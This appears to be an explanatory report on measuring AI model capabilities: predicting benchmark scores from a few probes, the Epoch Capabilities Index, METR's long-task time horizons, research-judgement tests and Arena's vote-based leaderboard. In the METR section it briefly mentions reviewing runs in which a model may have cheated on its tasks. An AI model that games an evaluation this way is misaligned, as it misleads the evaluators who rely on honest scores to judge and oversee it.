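These errors are lower than we should expect for the next model, because the researchers chose the probes using the same table on which they measured the error. Some of the final ten probes may have been chosen by luck. The table also has separate columns for closely related benchmarks, such as Humanity's Last Exam and its text-only version, which are easy to predict from each other. Zeng and Papailiopoulos describe the probe sets as specific to this table and advise choosing new ones when the data change.

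With half of each model's scores hidden, BenchPress also put 83.8% of pairs of models in the right order on a benchmark, excluding ties, and 92.1% of pairs whose true scores were at least five points apart. Many of these pairs compare a small or old model with a leading one, so they are easy to order. A developer choosing between two leading models should still run the benchmark that matters for that choice.

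### The test on new releases

A stricter experiment used 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and GPT-5.1 in November. For each one, the researchers fitted BenchPress only to models released earlier. They then gave BenchPress one, five or ten of the new model's scores, chosen at random, and used it to predict the others.

They counted each revealed score as a prediction with no error, which lowers the median. The last column of the table shows how much this matters for a model with 30 published scores.

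| Scores revealed | Median error, in points | Predictions with a larger error, if the model has 30 scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2 | 52% |
| 5 | 4.8 | 60% |
| 10 | 2.6 | 75% |

The fall from 9.2 points to 4.8 is mostly a real improvement. The 2.6 figure is much less impressive than it looks, because three-quarters of the actual predictions for such a model would miss by more than that. An error of about 5 points is similar to the difference a change of harness can make, so five known scores are enough for a rough picture of a new model.

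The experiment revealed a random selection of scores, so it did not test the recommended probes. Well-chosen probes may do better, but finding out how much better would require choosing a set in advance and testing it on later models.

### When the predictions fail

The error for the hardest model to predict was about 40 times the error for the easiest. Predictions were worse for models with few known scores, models without a close match among the others, weak models, and models that do not reason at length. When the researchers predicted the newest third of the models from three scores each, their errors were larger if they fitted BenchPress to the oldest third rather than the middle third.

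The benchmarks that were hard to predict had widely spread scores, few results, or no other benchmark that closely tracked them. Surprisingly, removing all other benchmarks on the same subject made no detectable difference to the accuracy of the predictions, so a mathematics score may be just as predictable from science and programming tests alone.

BenchPress can estimate how reliable each of its predictions is, based on how well the table covers the model and benchmark and on how much several prediction methods disagree. The median error was 3.1 points for the 60% of predictions rated most reliable and 1.8 for the top 20%. A developer could accept the predictions rated most reliable and run the benchmarks for the rest. But the least reliable predictions will tend to be for new benchmarks and unusual models, where the developer would learn most from a real result.

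### Sixteen questions from many benchmarks

Running five whole benchmarks still takes a lot of testing, as MMLU-Pro alone has about 12,000 questions. Krumdick and colleagues instead pick individual questions from many benchmarks. They gave 65 models the same 109,564 questions, covering 163 tasks from 27 datasets, and fitted an extended version of item response theory:

P(correct) = logistic(*a*(*θ*₀ + *k*₁*θ*₁ + *k*₂*θ*₂ + *k*₃*θ*₃ − *b*))

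As before, *a* is the question's discrimination and *b* its difficulty. The general ability *θ*₀ affects performance on every question. The weights *k*₁ to *k*₃ show how much the question depends on each of three further abilities, which the program finds from the data.

In each trial, 55 models served as reference models and ten as test cases. An adaptive test selected questions to reduce the uncertainty in its predictions for other tasks. After 16 questions, it predicted a model's scores on 112 tasks the model had not tried, with an average error below 7 percentage points. After 128 questions, the error was still about 5 to 6 points. Some of this error is unavoidable because each task's score came from 128 questions. For a model that is right 70% of the time, chance alone moves such a score by about 3 points on average.

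The method was more accurate on these tasks than one with a single ability, so the three extra abilities are useful. The researchers also had it weigh how informative each question is against how many tokens it uses, since a question about faulty data tables can use 60 times as many as one about world religions. This reduced the tokens needed for an average error of 7 points from 141,000 to 22,000. Simply choosing the questions that use the fewest tokens did not work.

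These tasks were new only to the model being tested. The reference models had already answered every question in them, so the method cannot predict scores on a benchmark that nobody has run. The researchers also split the models into reference and test groups at random, so the tested models were not systematically stronger than the reference models. They left reasoning models, the type that now leads most benchmarks, out of their main analysis, although a preliminary check suggested that the results apply to them too.

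BenchPress suits a developer who has only published scores to work with. This method needs complete records of individual answers, and building them took over seven million answers.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Some users want a single number for overall capability. The research group Epoch AI publishes one, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using a method described by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They apply the idea behind item response theory to whole benchmarks:

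expected score = logistic(*α*(*C* − *D*))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is how steeply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. Fitting all the values usually takes a few seconds.

The formula makes it possible to compare models that have no benchmark in common, as long as other results connect them. Even benchmarks that no model has taken together can be linked. Suppose *α* is 1 for three benchmarks, and two models have these scores:

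| Model | Easy benchmark | Medium benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 73% | 27% | – |
| New model | – | 73% | 27% |

A score of 73% means the model's capability is one unit above the benchmark's difficulty, and 27% means it is one unit below. The medium benchmark is therefore two units harder than the easy one, and the hard benchmark is two units harder than the medium one. The new model is two units more capable than the old one. It should score about 95% on the easy benchmark, and the old model should score about 5% on the hard one.

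An unreliable link between benchmarks makes the whole scale less certain. If developers had trained the new model specifically for the medium benchmark, the formula would overestimate both the model's capability and the difficulty of the hard benchmark. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks anyway, because few models have done well on them.

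The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. A model needs at least four benchmark results to get a score. Epoch AI refits the whole scale as new results come in, so a model's score can change even if nobody has retested it.

The scores come with wide error bars. For the original version, Ho and colleagues measured how far they could move a model's capability before the formula fitted the data 5% worse, which does not correspond to a stated probability. These are some of the intervals that Epoch AI published for models up to the middle of 2026:

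| Model | ECI | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 158.4 to 170.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 158.2 to 169.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.6 | 156.4 to 165.9 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 147.3 to 156.3 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 129.3 | 127.0 to 133.3 |

The top three intervals overlap heavily, so the order of those models is uncertain. The intervals also extend much further up than down, especially for the strongest models, probably because those models get nearly everything right on many benchmarks. A score near 100% puts a lower limit on a model's capability but hardly any upper limit. The width of the intervals is uncertain too. The interval for OpenAI's o3 runs from 144.4 to 153.0 in the same set of results, but from 145.3 to 148.5 in another set that Epoch AI published on the trend in leading models.

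As of November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 holds the record with a score of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The previous month, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 shared the lead at 169 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, so a five-point lead equals roughly four months of progress. If the interval for Fable 5.2 is like the one for Fable 5, it runs from about 171 to 182.

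One number can also hide differences between subjects. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 166 overall, but 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower overall (164) but higher on software engineering (167). Ho and colleagues found similar differences among earlier models. Several Claude models did better than the formula predicted on software repairs and worse on a benchmark that uses images, while Gemini models tended to do the opposite.

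### A fitted scale or an average?

The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes a simpler approach in its Intelligence Index, which averages results from a common set of tests. O'Shei (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a score of 65 across nine sets of tests. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) places GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 59.

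Anyone can work out why a model's average score rose, and testing another model does not change that average. But comparing averages is only fair if every model takes the same benchmarks. Suppose model A scores 90% on an easy benchmark and 60% on a medium one, while model B scores 80% on the medium one and 40% on a hard one. A has the higher average, 75% against 60%, even though B did better on the only benchmark they both took. A fitted scale can account for the difficulty of B's other benchmark.

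Calculating the average also requires running every benchmark in it. Each task took Fable 5.2 about 45 minutes and cost $26.54, and the model generated 275 million tokens in all. An average is a good way to summarise full testing, while a fitted scale can give a rough answer from whatever results already exist.

Neither kind of index measures how well a model would do a job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. In an earlier round of 11 tasks, the best models did well at coding and data analysis but poorly at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. One reason benchmarks predict one another closely may be that they all favour well-defined tasks.

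### If the next model is different

All these methods assume that the next model's abilities will follow the same pattern as those of earlier models, which isn't guaranteed. Mathematics and programming may improve together mainly because every large developer trains its models on both. A company could build a model that excels at mathematics and science but can barely use a computer. BenchPress, using the cheap probe set, would probably still predict good scores for it on computer tasks. By contrast, Epoch AI warns that the ECI may give a highly specialised model a low score even if it is very capable in its own field.

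The 27 new releases are fairly good evidence that the pattern holds through ordinary progress, but weaker evidence that it would hold through a sudden change in how models work. The test period began after the first reasoning models had appeared, so it did not show how well BenchPress would have worked when they arrived.

A developer could also train a model to do well on the probes. Practice on similar questions may be enough, even without contamination. Suppose such practice raises a model's results on all five probes by half a standard deviation and improves nothing else. In the earlier example, the predicted score on an unrelated benchmark would rise from 62% to about 71%, even though the model had not improved on it. Running that benchmark would reveal the mistake, but the purpose of the probes is to avoid running it.

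The trials of BenchPress did not include a model deliberately trained to score well on the few benchmarks used as probes. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, and sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do so more aggressively. If so, its index may understate how far open models are behind closed ones. Publishing a short list of probes would strengthen the incentive to optimise for them, because five benchmarks are easier to train for than 133.

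An evaluator can guard against both problems by running a few extra benchmarks, chosen at random after the developer has finished training, and comparing the results with the predictions. If the predictions are sound, each score should have about a 50% chance of falling below its prediction. If the errors were also independent, all five scores in a set of five would fall below their predictions only about 3% of the time. The errors are not fully independent, so five low scores would justify more testing but would not prove that the developer had trained for the probes. Tests of dangerous abilities should not depend on this check, because a model can be unusually good at one of them while its other scores match their predictions.

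## Can ability at long tasks be measured quickly?

The methods so far work best on questions that a model can answer in seconds or minutes. Developers and safety evaluators also want to know whether a model can finish work that takes a skilled person hours or days, such as building software or running a series of experiments. Tests of such work are hard to shorten, partly because they contain few tasks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measurements of this kind. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, the number that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. If a model tried all 31 and solved half, the margin of error would still be about 18 percentage points.

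Each run also costs much more than asking a question. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) gives a median cost of $3.26 and a maximum of $32 for one software repair from SWE-bench Verified. Finding out how long the tasks take people adds to the expense. If an evaluator writes 30 tasks of 27 hours each and pays two professionals to try each one, the work takes 1,620 hours and costs $162,000 at $100 an hour. Attempts that fail do not provide a finishing time.

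Before Claude Opus 5.5 was released, METR (2026) had access to it for only 10 business days and tested it on five tasks.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. The horizon therefore measures the difficulty of tasks, with human time as the unit. A model with a two-hour horizon may work for less than two hours, because AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them separately in an hour.

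METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure, which has five steps:

1. Pay professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task, and take the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the task counts as four hours. Where there is no reliable time, an expert estimates it.
2. Try the model on a small separate set of tasks to find a harness that suits it.
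3. Run the model six times on each task in the main set, or about 1,000 runs in total.
4. Fit a falling curve to the success rates, with the logarithm of human time along the bottom.
5. Read off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The runs could in theory finish in about a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks. Software breaks, tasks need repairs, and people have to check runs in which the model may have cheated.

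The curve in step 4 gives the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* as

P(success) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *h* is the time horizon and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the item response formula with the logarithm of human time in place of a fitted difficulty. Suppose a model has these success rates:

| Human time | Success rate | Tasks in test A | Tasks in test B |
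|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% | 10 | 18 |
| 1 hour | 80% | 10 | 18 |
| 4 hours | 50% | 10 | 2 |
| 16 hours | 20% | 10 | 2 |

The curve fits exactly with *h* = 4 hours and *β* = 1, but each success rate comes from a limited number of tasks. If each task gives one independent result, the 95% range for the horizon in test A is about 1.8 to 9 hours. Test B also has 40 tasks, but only four of them take four hours or more, and its range is about 1 to 17 hours. Adding more 15-minute tasks would barely narrow this range.

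METR's early results had this problem. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the original set had only six tasks lasting two to four hours, and most were cybersecurity contests. A developer could therefore have raised its model's horizon by training on such contests.

An evaluator who is short of time should cut the number of runs per task before cutting the number of tasks, because repeating runs is a poor substitute for having more tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. If each run of a task in that last group had an even chance of success, doing one run per task instead of six would widen the margin of error by only about 18%.

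### How much the estimate can move

In a review of its statistical choices, METR (2026) found that the 95% interval around a horizon often extends a factor of two in each direction. Most of this uncertainty comes from the selection of tasks. About 15% of the tasks were public, and leaving them out cut the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to just over seven. Almost all of that drop came from five machine-learning research tasks on which the model did unusually well.

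The estimated horizon also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. METR took Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. The altered results describe a strictly better model, but the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The occasional failures on easy tasks had made the curve shallower, and a shallower curve stays above 50% for longer. With other reasonable curves, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 35%.

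The human times are uncertain as well. METR calculates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The longest tasks in the set are probably there partly because somebody overestimated how long they take, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR's correction lowers those horizons by roughly 30%, though it cannot rule out anything from zero to 60%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found an error in the opposite direction. METR ignores people who tried a task and failed, and accounting for them raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

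The trend is much more reliable than any single horizon. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% under every variation. An error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same amount does not change the doubling time. One possible exception, which ErnestScribbler could not test, is that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people.

Equal multiples of a time horizon also don't represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted results for 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for the models as tasks that take 30. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours,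 though both are tenfold increases. A quick test made up of tasks that take people two to 30 minutes would not measure a horizon well, because a small change in ability in that range looks like a large change in the horizon.

### Horizons of more than a day

In early 2026, METR's tasks gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours, and the newest models could already do most of the tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported results from new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours, up from about an hour in March 2025, and horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

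At that pace, a factor-of-two error corresponds to 3.6 months of progress. Two weeks of testing takes up a noticeable part of the time before the next model arrives.

Kinniment and colleagues say in their title that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". One difficulty is that strong models fail few of the existing tasks, so their estimated horizons depend on a handful of very long tasks and on the choice of curve fitted to the results. Replacing the tasks with harder ones means timing people as they work on them for days.

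The remaining weaknesses are in work that a program cannot mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the tasks METR used to examine judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In the other, models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, but a 27-hour horizon on checkable tasks does not show how long a task the same model could do when success is a matter of judgement.

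### Running only some of the tasks

A developer often only needs to know which of two agents is better. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed public results to find out how early this could have been determined. For each pair of agents, Huang revealed the task results in many random orders, stopping after 5%, 10%, 15% and so on. At each stop, Huang used a simple statistical rule to conclude that one agent led by more than a chosen amount, conclude that it did not, or leave the question open.

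A share of the tasks counted as enough if the rate of wrong conclusions was at most 5% in each direction, the tasks covered every group in the benchmark, and at most a quarter of comparisons were inconclusive.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Share needed to detect any lead | Lead of over 5 points | Lead of over 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (using apps) | 585 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| tau-bench (customer service) | 278 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
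| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | about 500 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite (software repair) | 300 | Over 95% | 55% | 35% |

After a quarter of SWE-bench Verified had been run, the rule rarely reached a wrong conclusion, but it left 94% of comparisons undecided. Reporting only the error rate would make this partial run look misleadingly good.

The larger shares partly reflect Huang's strict coverage rule, which required the tasks to include each software project roughly in proportion to its size. When Huang allowed each project to be one task short, 75% of SWE-bench Lite was enough to detect any lead.

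Running the cheapest tasks first saves money, but it can give misleading comparisons between agents. Huang tried this on tau-bench, where the cheapest quarter of the tasks accounted for only 11.5% of the cost but never covered the three areas of customer service properly. In the full results, one agent led by more than 5 points in five comparisons, and in four of them the cheap tasks wrongly indicated that it did not. Huang compared only four agents, so the exact failure rate means little, but cheap tasks are clearly not a random sample. They tend to come from particular subjects and are probably easier.

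Ndzomga instead keeps only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. These tasks separate agents best, for the same reason that an adaptive test selects questions a model has an even chance of answering correctly. Across benchmarks for coding, web browsing and general assistance, this filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks.

The rankings held up better than the scores when Ndzomga tested agents with a new harness. With the best selection method, reduced sets still ordered about 90% of agent pairs correctly, but they could predict 65% of the variation in full scores, down from 90% in the easiest trial. So a developer could use such a set to choose between two agents, but should not report the estimated score as if it came from the full test.

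The filter also removes the tasks most likely to reveal a large advance. Suppose a benchmark has 40 easy tasks, 40 medium ones and 20 hard ones, and the filter keeps only the medium ones. Two new agents solve every easy and medium task, but one also solves 15 of the hard tasks while the other solves none. They score 95% and 80% on the full benchmark, but both score 100% on the reduced one. Ndzomga recommends running the full benchmark for major jumps in capability. The filter was unsuitable for SciCode, a set of scientific programming tasks, because only four of its 65 tasks fell in the middle range.

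### Predicting success without a run

Another approach is to predict from a task's description whether an agent will succeed. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) did this for four coding benchmarks in *Agent Psychometrics*. They estimated each task's difficulty from existing results, then trained a simple statistical model to predict that difficulty from the problem statement, the surrounding code, the correct solution and the tests that check it. For some of the predictions, a language model also rated the task on features such as how much specialist knowledge it needs.

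They split an agent's ability into a part for the model and a part for the harness:

P(success) = logistic(model ability + harness ability − task difficulty)

If a model has ability 1, its harness has ability 0.5 and the task has difficulty 1.5, the chance of success is 50%. With a harness of ability 1, the chance rises to 62%. Scoring the model and harness separately lets the researchers combine leaderboards that tested the same models in different harnesses, and predict how a model that has already been tested will do in a harness it hasn't been tried with.

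The predictions beat simple averages both for new tasks and for new combinations of model and harness. Benchmark designers can use them to check the difficulty of draft tasks without paying for hundreds of runs. They are much less useful for appraising a new model, because the formula needs that model's ability, which has to come from results. Ge and colleagues had to leave unfamiliar models and harnesses out of their tests. A developer with a new model would still need to run it on some tasks, though the predicted difficulties could help choose them.

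Ling and colleagues describe methods that estimate a model's score on an expensive benchmark from its results on a cheaper set of tasks. Like probe benchmarks, these methods rely on patterns among earlier models. For example, estimates based on short coding problems may be accurate for long software projects while every model loses track of its plan after a few hours, but far too low for the first model that does not.

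Some forecasters infer a time horizon from a general index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such estimates with the horizons that OpenAI and Google reported for research work inside their own companies. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of this gap reflects a difference in the type of work, because METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, while work inside a company usually depends on people, earlier decisions and unfamiliar code. Even so, an index is not a reliable way to estimate how long a model can do real research.

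Human timings are the slowest part to collect. *WeirdML Time Horizons* avoids collecting them by using a language model's estimates of how long people would take on the machine-learning tasks in *WeirdML*. A single curve fits the resulting trend well, but a good fit does not show that the estimated times are right. The estimates also describe a median AI researcher working without AI help, whereas METR timed experienced professionals and let some of them use AI, so the two sets of horizons are not directly comparable.

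### Testing one part of the work

A model may fail a long research task because it chose a bad experiment or because it wrote faulty code, and the final score does not show which. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures only the ability to design experiments and learn from the results. The model under test describes each experiment in words. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on one GPU and reports the results. The tested model then decides what to try next.

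The test has eight tasks, such as choosing training data or modelling human preferences. Each run ends after 40 hours of GPU use or 120 hours in total, whichever comes first. Jaffe and Sherburn ran each of 20 models six times per task. They also recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, who used the same coding agent but chose their experiments without AI help. They used the best expert attempt on each task as the standard.

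The main result is a compute multiplier. If the expert needs 40 GPU hours to reach a given score and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). GPT-4, from 2023, had 0.03. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months.

Jaffe and Sherburn found a much slower trend in the same runs when they compared only the quality of the final results, ignoring how much computing the models used to get there. By this measure, the models' performance relative to the experts doubled every 14.6 months. The models' speed at reaching good results has improved faster than the quality of their final results.

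The interval for Opus 5.5 is wide mainly because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier can vary enormously from task to task. More runs of the same tasks would not fix this.

Separating the two roles does not seem to distort the measurement. Opus 4.8's multiplier was 0.80 when it did both jobs and 0.84 when it only chose the experiments. But separating the roles cost more, at about $190 per run compared with $101. Runs with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, far less than the $9,123 per run for experts, so 48 runs would cost about $13,500. The test is quick only because runs can happen at the same time, and it could still take five days.

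Stopping each run early would save time but could hide recent progress. A limit of 30 GPU hours would have missed later improvements in 21% of GPT-5's runs and 43% of runs by the newer Claude Fable 5.1. Any shortened long task has this problem, because newer models may differ from older ones mainly in what they do near the end.

TasteVal also leaves out much of what researchers do. Every task comes with a clear score, and the model does not choose which problem to work on. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of the tasks, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. Transcripts also showed that Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was luck. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied by luck and later ignored improvements smaller than that.

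In a much faster test, models predict the result of an experiment from its description and the results so far. This needs no GPU time once the real results exist. On 1,173 experiments from TasteVal, models have closed about half the gap between assuming that the last score will repeat and making the best predictions possible given random variation in the results. Good predictions help a researcher avoid wasted experiments, but research also requires thinking of experiments worth running.

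*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests another part of research judgement. Models choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, and an answer counts as right if it matches the preference of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 was right on 60% of the 92 pairs, while the estimated agreement between people was 77%. A test of this size takes little time, but its margin of error is about 10 points, so Fable 5's result is barely distinguishable from guessing. The test also measures agreement with experts' opinions before anyone has done the research, whereas TasteVal measures what happens when the experiments are run.

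### When a short test is enough

A developer can answer some questions about ability at long tasks by running each of 20 well-chosen tasks once. Suppose a safety rule applies to models with a horizon of at least eight hours, and the evaluator already has 20 varied tasks of that length. If the model solves only two, its horizon on such tasks is almost certainly shorter than eight hours, since a model with an eight-hour horizon would solve two or fewer in only about one of every 5,000 tests. If it solves ten, its horizon could be anywhere from about three to 20 hours, assuming the same curve as in the earlier example, so the evaluator needs more tasks.

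Reduced sets of tasks can also rank agents that resemble earlier ones, as long as the tasks have checkable answers and the gaps between the agents are not too small. For a model that may surpass its predecessors, the evaluator needs full-length runs on tasks that those predecessors failed. When success is a matter of judgement, people also have to assess the results, which may slow the test more than the model's running time does.

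## What do head-to-head votes measure?

Many requests, such as writing a toast for a sister's wedding, have no single correct answer, but most people can say which of two responses they prefer. Arena, the best-known site that collects these preferences, began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and later took the name LMArena. It now reports over 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes.

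Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* explains that a user types a request, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names, and any votes the user casts on them after that don't count. A new model needs at least 1,000 votes before it appears on the leaderboard.

### From votes to ratings

Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each competitor a positive strength *π*. The chance that model *i* beats model *j* is

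P(*i* beats *j*) = *π*ᵢ/(*π*ᵢ + *π*ⱼ)

A model with strength 3 beats a model with strength 1 in 75% of votes. Leaderboards usually show strengths on the Elo scale, familiar from chess, where *π* = 10^(*R*/400) and *R* is the rating. The formula then becomes

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1/(1 + 10^((*R*ⱼ − *R*ᵢ)/400))

Only the gap between two ratings matters. The last column of the table shows how many votes between two models are needed to shrink the 95% margin of error to the leader's win rate minus 50%.

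| Gap in Elo points | Leader's share of votes | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64% | 50 |
| 35 | 55% | 380 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 4,600 |
| 2 | 50.3% | 116,000 |

A model that leads by 35 rating points wins about 55% of votes. Distinguishing 55% from 50% takes roughly 400 independent votes, or about 800 for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Votes from the same person aren't independent, so 50 votes from one person who likes bullet points give less information than 50 votes from different people.

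Leading models are separated by much less than 35 points. In September, IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reported a ranking in which Claude Fable 5 had 1507 points, with a margin of error of 5, and Claude Opus 4.6 had 1505, with a margin of 4. The top ten models were within 15 points of each other. Qwen3.8 Max, in 22nd place with 1480, would still win about 46% of votes against the leader. Arena therefore shows a "rank spread" beside each model's rank, giving the best and worst places the model could hold within the margins of error.

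Arena fits all the ratings together, choosing the values that make the recorded votes most probable. Chess ratings instead change a little after every game. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) note in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that ratings updated after every game never settle on the true values, while ratings fitted together do if true values exist.

A joint fit can also compare models that have never been paired. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should win 76% of votes against C. This prediction fails if the models' strengths depend on the kind of request, for example if A was paired with B mostly on poetry and B with C mostly on code. Uneven numbers of votes also cause problems. The University of Michigan (2025) reported a study in which Bradley–Terry ratings were accurate only when comparisons were spread evenly across the models.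 Arena compensates by giving less weight to battles between models that appear often. It improved this weighting in July 2025, and its margins of error became wider.

### What voters can and cannot judge

Votes cover requests that no benchmark designer would think of. Arena says around 70% of each month's prompts are new, which makes answers hard to memorise. Voters also notice things that a marking program usually misses and that a company selling a chatbot needs to know, such as whether an answer is clear and whether the model understood what the voter meant.

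But voters judge only what they can see. Suppose two models write equally well, but 5% of one model's answers and 15% of the other's contain an error that readers won't notice. Each wins half the votes, so they get the same rating, although one is wrong three times as often. The problem is worst where people most need help, as with a drug dose or a legal question. In programming, users may not discover a fault until weeks after the vote.

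The voters' requests are not typical of all work either. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) points out that software developers are overrepresented among the site's users, and that the site limited prompts to 12,000 characters. It cites a sample of 33,000 conversations that included dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that leaderboards based on head-to-head votes measure how persuasive answers are to typical users rather than performance in sustained work. "Persuasive" seems too strong when users can check the result, for example by testing whether a web page works. The word is fair for other requests, and the paper is right that votes on single answers don't measure performance in sustained work.

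Arena has tried to cover longer work with Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026 and records user behavior, such as whether people download the resulting file, express disapproval or ask for another try. These signals are hard to define well. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* explains that until September 2026, the "steerability" score counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. A model therefore earned no credit for getting everything right the first time, and making more mistakes gave it more chances to pass.

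### The pull of length and style

Voters tend to prefer longer answers. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) measured this preference by adding style to the rating formula (LMSYS is the research group that then ran the site). With length alone, the formula is

P(A wins) = logistic(*β*_A − *β*_B + *γz*)

where *β* is a model's strength and *z* is the difference in length divided by the combined length of the two answers, then put on a standard scale. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 2%, while answers of 20 and 40 differ by 33%. The program finds *γ* from the votes along with the strengths.

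LMSYS also included the numbers of lists, headers and bold phrases in its regression. Length had a coefficient of 0.249, and none of the others exceeded 0.031. If the coefficients are per standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival wins about 56% of votes between equally strong models. That advantage equals 43 Elo points, more than the gap between first and 22nd place in September 2026.

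After the correction for style, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Arena now seems to correct for style by default, since it announced an exception for its search leaderboard in August 2025.

The correction can remove preferences that reflect real quality. For example, voters may rightly prefer a longer answer because it explains each step of a calculation. LMSYS acknowledged that its analysis was observational and proposed randomised trials. The correction also doesn't address errors that voters miss, since short, plain answers can contain them too.

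In a later analysis, Arena had an AI model classify the tone of answers. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them. These are raw win rates, so they may partly reflect which models tend to be cheerful. When Arena also adjusted its rankings for tone and emojis, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped, and Claude 3.7 rose.

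Llama 4 caused a dispute in April 2025, when an experimental version of it ranked second on LMArena. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, users found that the version Meta released to the public did not give the expressive, emoji-filled answers that had won the votes. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental model for human preference. LMArena published over 2,000 of the battles and changed its rules.

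Arena found two more biases in 2026, after it started turning a tenth of ordinary chats into battles. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena corrected for each bias by adding a term to the formula. Showdown, a rival voting site described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, also corrects for how long an answer takes to load.

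### Private tests and unequal data

*The Leaderboard Illusion* is the most detailed criticism of the site. Singh and colleagues examined 2 million battles and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025 and found that some developers tested many private versions of a model and published only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions on the main leaderboard before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested ten.

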